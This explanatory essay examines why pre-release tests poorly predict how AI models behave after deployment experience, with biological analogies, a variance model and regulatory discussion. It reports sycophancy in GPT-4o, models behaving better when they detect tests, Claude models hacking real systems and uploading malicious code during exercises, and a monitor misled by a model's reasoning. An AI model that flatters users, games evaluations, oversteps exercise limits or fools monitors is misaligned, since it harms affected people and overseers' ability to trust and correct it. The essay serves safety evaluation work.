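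OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company had told testers to focus on tone and style, without specifically asking them to look for sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users liked it in A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions. Those tests were not much of an independent check, because training had already rewarded the model for pleasing users. In its first account, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

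As in an evolutionary trap, a usually reliable cue, the thumbs-up, came to favor a harmful choice. Unlike a road that attracts mayflies, though, the model's answers changed through training to attract more approval, which is closer to how a mimic evolves.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after releasing it, and returned users to an earlier version. It could reverse the change for everyone because all copies of the model shared the faulty weights. If each copy had learned from its own user to flatter and stored the habit in memory, restoring the old weights would have left those memories in place.

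## How well tests before release predict a learner's behavior

Developers test a model before they release it, when it has no experience of the people who will use it. This *pre-release assessment* measures a few points on the model's reaction norm. In clean water, the *Daphnia* from ponds with and without fish had similar defense scores, and only predator cues revealed how different they were. A developer who tests only copies without experience of users could similarly miss a difference in how two models respond to that experience.

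### How experience weakens a test

Suppose a score measures some behavior, such as how readily a model gives in to pressure from users. A deployed copy's score, *D*, is the model's own tendency, *M*, plus an effect of that copy's experience, *E*:

$$D = M + E$$

Suppose also that the test measures *M* exactly, and that *E* averages zero and is independent of *M*. Across a range of models, the correlation between the test score and the deployed score is then

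$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M)\,[\mathrm{Var}(M)+\mathrm{Var}(E)]}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}}$$

The fraction under the second root is the share of the variance in deployed behavior that comes from the model. The table sets Var(*M*) to 4. Its last column gives the share of a model's copies that end up more than 6 points above the model's test score, assuming *E* follows a bell curve.

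| Variance from experience | Correlation between test and deployment | Copies more than 6 points above the test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | About 1 in a billion |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.13% |
| 12 | 0.50 | 4.2% |

If a copy becomes harmful at 6 points above the test score, a developer with a million copies in use should expect no harmful copies in the first case and about 42,000 in the last, even though the test is equally accurate in both.

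The correlation also depends on how much the models differ. If developers make their models more alike, so that Var(*M*) falls from 4 to 1 while Var(*E*) stays at 4, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.45, even though experience affects each copy as much as before.

A model's average behavior is easier to predict, because independent effects of experience mostly cancel out. Even when Var(*E*) is 12, the average of 10,000 copies will usually be within 0.1 points of the test score. But the effects don't cancel out if experience moves all the copies in the same direction, much as a shared cue can mislead a whole lineage in the same year. If all users reward flattery and this adds 3 points to every copy's score, the average rises by 3 points. If every model's average rises by the same amount, the correlation between test and deployment scores doesn't change, so a developer who only checked whether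 the models kept their ranking would miss the shift.

The formula also fails if models respond differently to the same experience. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed more of its answers than Claude Sonnet 4 did after a debate, but fewer after doing its own research, so a single test score for each model can't predict both results.

### Repeatability in animals

Biologists who study animal personality face a similar problem, because they want to know whether an animal that is bold today will be bold next month. They measure *repeatability*, which *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation* defines as

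$$R = \frac{\text{variance among individuals}}{\text{variance among individuals} + \text{variance within individuals}}$$

*R* is the same kind of fraction as the one under the square root in the model of test and deployment. The square root of *R* is the correlation between an animal's true average and a single observation. The correlation between two single observations is lower, equal to *R*, because chance and circumstances affect both.

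*Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others* reports that a 2009 meta-analysis by Bell, Hankison and Laskowski found an average repeatability of 0.37 for behavior. This means that one observation of an animal has a correlation of 0.37 with the next. Even the animal's exact average, learned from many tests, would have a correlation of only 0.61 with the next observation.

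Repeatability varies with the behavior. *The role of individual behavioral traits on fishway passage attempt behavior* reports that Bell and colleagues found values of about 0.25 for activity and 0.5 for exploration. But in *Active crocodiles are less sociable*, a ten-year study of 118 crocodiles, activity was the most repeatable of three behaviors, at 0.37, and sociability was the least, at 0.13.

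Sometimes behavior depends more on the situation than on the individual. *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants* separated the variance due to the individual elephant from the variance due to the social event where researchers observed it. The elephant accounted for 14% of the variance in aggression and the event for 27%. For retreating from others, the figures were 1% and 50%.

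Consistent behavior in one setting may not predict behavior in another. The cricket researchers found repeatabilities of 0.25 to 0.32 for shyness, exploration and activity in the laboratory, but these traits predicted only some aspects of the same crickets' behavior in the wild.

The average of 0.37 can't simply be applied to AI models. Animals differ in their genes and upbringing, but copies of a model start out identical, so the closest equivalent to an individual animal is a model rather than one of its copies. Nobody has published a comparable average for AI models.

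### When the test is itself a cue

The argument so far assumes that a test fairly samples the model's behavior without experience. This assumption fails if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. When a behavior is rewarded in tests but not in use, selection favors models that show it only in tests. This would be an innate conditional response like the *Daphnia* helmet, with signs of a test as the cue, and it need not involve an intention to deceive.

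Suppose a developer releases only models that pass a safety test, and customers then prefer models that finish more of their tasks. A careful model always passes and finishes 60% of its tasks. A reckless model would finish all of them but never passes. A conditional model is careful when it takes its situation for a test and reckless when it doesn't. If it judges the situation correctly with probability *r*, its chance of passing multiplied by its success in use is

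$$r\,(0.6 + 0.4r)$$

The same product for the careful model is 0.6, so selection favors the conditional model when *r* is above about 0.69. If models must pass ten tests instead of one, and the conditional model's errors are independent across tests, *r* has to be above about 0.95. But if all ten tests share a telltale sign, such as an obviously invented company name, the extra tests make little difference.

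Anthropic warns that as models become more capable, they may recognize evaluations and behave better during them. It has also found signs that a model's answers depend on who will see them. When its researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 whether its actions might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, compared with 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

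### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organizations' computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

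In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, it described its surroundings as simulated.

Further experiments cast doubt on Anthropic's initial conclusion that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from the run separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly judged the evidence to be real only about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed part of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point, the model said its target might be real in 88% of these replays,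 up from about 11%, but it went outside the exercise about as often as before. It gave up its original way of uploading the code only when a message stated outright that the model was connected to a live computer on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the code in 22% of replays.

Training may have contributed to the mistake. Anthropic says many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models toward assuming that they are in one. Suppose 99% of a model's past situations were simulated, and it sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds still favor a simulation by 99 to 20, so the model should give that a probability of 83%. After a second, independent sign of the same strength, that probability should fall to 20%. A strong expectation could therefore explain why Mythos 5 dismissed the first sign,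 but not why it kept dismissing further signs for hours.

The model's own recent actions also seem to have influenced it. Shortly after it committed to uploading the code, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions. Fewer than 200 actions later, in a run of 1,881, this had fallen to about 15%, a drop that a short test would have missed. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it.

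A belief that the environment was simulated doesn't explain all four incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted misbehavior this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Only one of two candidate versions of Mythos 5 had trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting around a restriction. The other did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so the tests couldn't separate the two. Anthropic released the version without that training because employees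 found it more usable, and now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with similar conditions. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, so the results don't show how often these models would take such actions on real systems.

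The researchers also gave different models the records of three incidents, each cut off just before a harmful action, and measured how often each model declined to take that action.

| Model | Mythos 5 incident | Research model incident | Opus 4.7 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | About 85% | About 75% | About 82% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | About 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | About 80% | About 25% | About 48% |
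| Mythos 5 | About 23% | About 38% | 20–41% |

Opus 5 was much safer than Mythos 5 with the first record and less safe with the second, so their reaction norms cross. If a developer had used only one record, the ranking would have depended on which one. However, the test covered only a single turn. Except for Mythos 5 in its own incident, the models in the table were also continuing another model's actions and might not have reached the same point on their own.

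### Testing a learner

Since a model's copies start out identical, a developer can give many of them different histories, ask them all the same questions, and measure how much the answers vary. Repeating each history several times shows how much of the variation is random. The rest estimates Var(*E*), if the histories resemble real use.

Tests need many histories to catch rare problems. If one history in 100 makes a model harmful, a test of 100 histories has a 37% chance of missing the problem, and a test of 300 has a 5% chance. If one in 10,000 does, the developer needs about 30,000 histories to get the same 5% chance, although about 100 of a million users would have such a history. The histories also need to be long. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied was stable until round 60, so it would have passed a 50-round test. Anthropic is adapting its tests to include runs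 of thousands of turns, but it says that messages from simulated people can sound as if a language model wrote them, which may reveal that the history is a test.

Another approach is to test how a model learns rather than what it has learned so far. For example, a developer could give one set of copies a high rating for granting an unjustified refund and another set a high rating for politely refusing one, then compare how they handle other requests. If a single rating changes how a model treats every customer, the model learns too readily from ratings, even if it behaved well at first. Such a test can point to problems that could arise from experiences nobody thought to simulate. But the way a model learns may also change. If it stores a note to trust a certain user's corrections, it will learn differently from that user afterward.

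A developer can also limit how much experience can change a model, for instance by capping its memory or resetting it regularly. Halving all effects of experience cuts their variance to a quarter. In the earlier example, this would reduce Var(*E*) from 12 to 3, raise the correlation from 0.50 to 0.76, and reduce the share of harmful copies from 4.2% to about 0.03%. It could also halve the benefit of learning.

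In a staged release, a small group of real users gets the model first. This avoids most signs of a test and can quickly reveal problems that affect all copies. It can miss slow changes, because a user who has one session a day will have had only seven after a week. Whether it catches a problem also depends on what the developer measures. For example, users in OpenAI's A/B tests liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

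After full release, the developer can test a model again whenever something important changes, such as the size of its memory or the kind of work it does. Monitoring can show when a new test is needed, but a model's reasoning can mislead the monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's claims that everything was simulated and classified the actions as allowed. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the record, the same monitor flagged about 50%. Other Anthropic monitors, built to block attempts to leave a test environment, reliably caught the behavior.

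### Rules for systems that change after approval

Some regulators already approve systems that will change. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorize a medical device with a *predetermined change control plan*. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 2022, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change that follows the plan.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for changing an AI device should contain. The manufacturer should describe the changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. It should also specify what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the data. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record this and leave the device as it was. The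 FDA reissued this non-binding guidance in August 2025.

A plan can include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals or patients. The FDA says automatic changes add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. If the only rule were that an update may not lower accuracy by more than one percentage point, ten updates could reduce it from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. A comparison with the original would reveal the decline. Similarly, when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one, US law requires a comparison with the existing device as the FDA authorized it, before any changes made under its plan for later changes.

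This approach suits devices with a narrow purpose. The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, but the developer of a general assistant can't list everything that users might teach it.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as *high-risk*, such as those that rank job applicants. A provider must assess whether such a system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, *Article 43* exempts changes from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes at that time. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, providers carry out the assessment themselves.

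That wording predates July 2026, when an EU regulation amended the Act, including Article 43 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. They start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Council of the EU, 2026). Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the rules will combine with existing medical device law when a device keeps learning.

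CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose series had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, points out that the exception covers only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment, which gives providers a reason to define that assessment broadly. A permitted change can also affect other systems. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterward. An update that makes the first system more accurate may make the second work less well, because its developer tested it with the old estimates. No one has changed the second system, so nothing requires a new assessment of it.

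The rule also requires an assessed system for comparison, which general-purpose assistants usually lack. A company that turns one into a recruiting tool becomes responsible for assessing that tool. But CERRE notes that an assistant able to plan and use other software might start doing high-risk work without anyone choosing to use it that way, and the Act does not make clear who would then be responsible.
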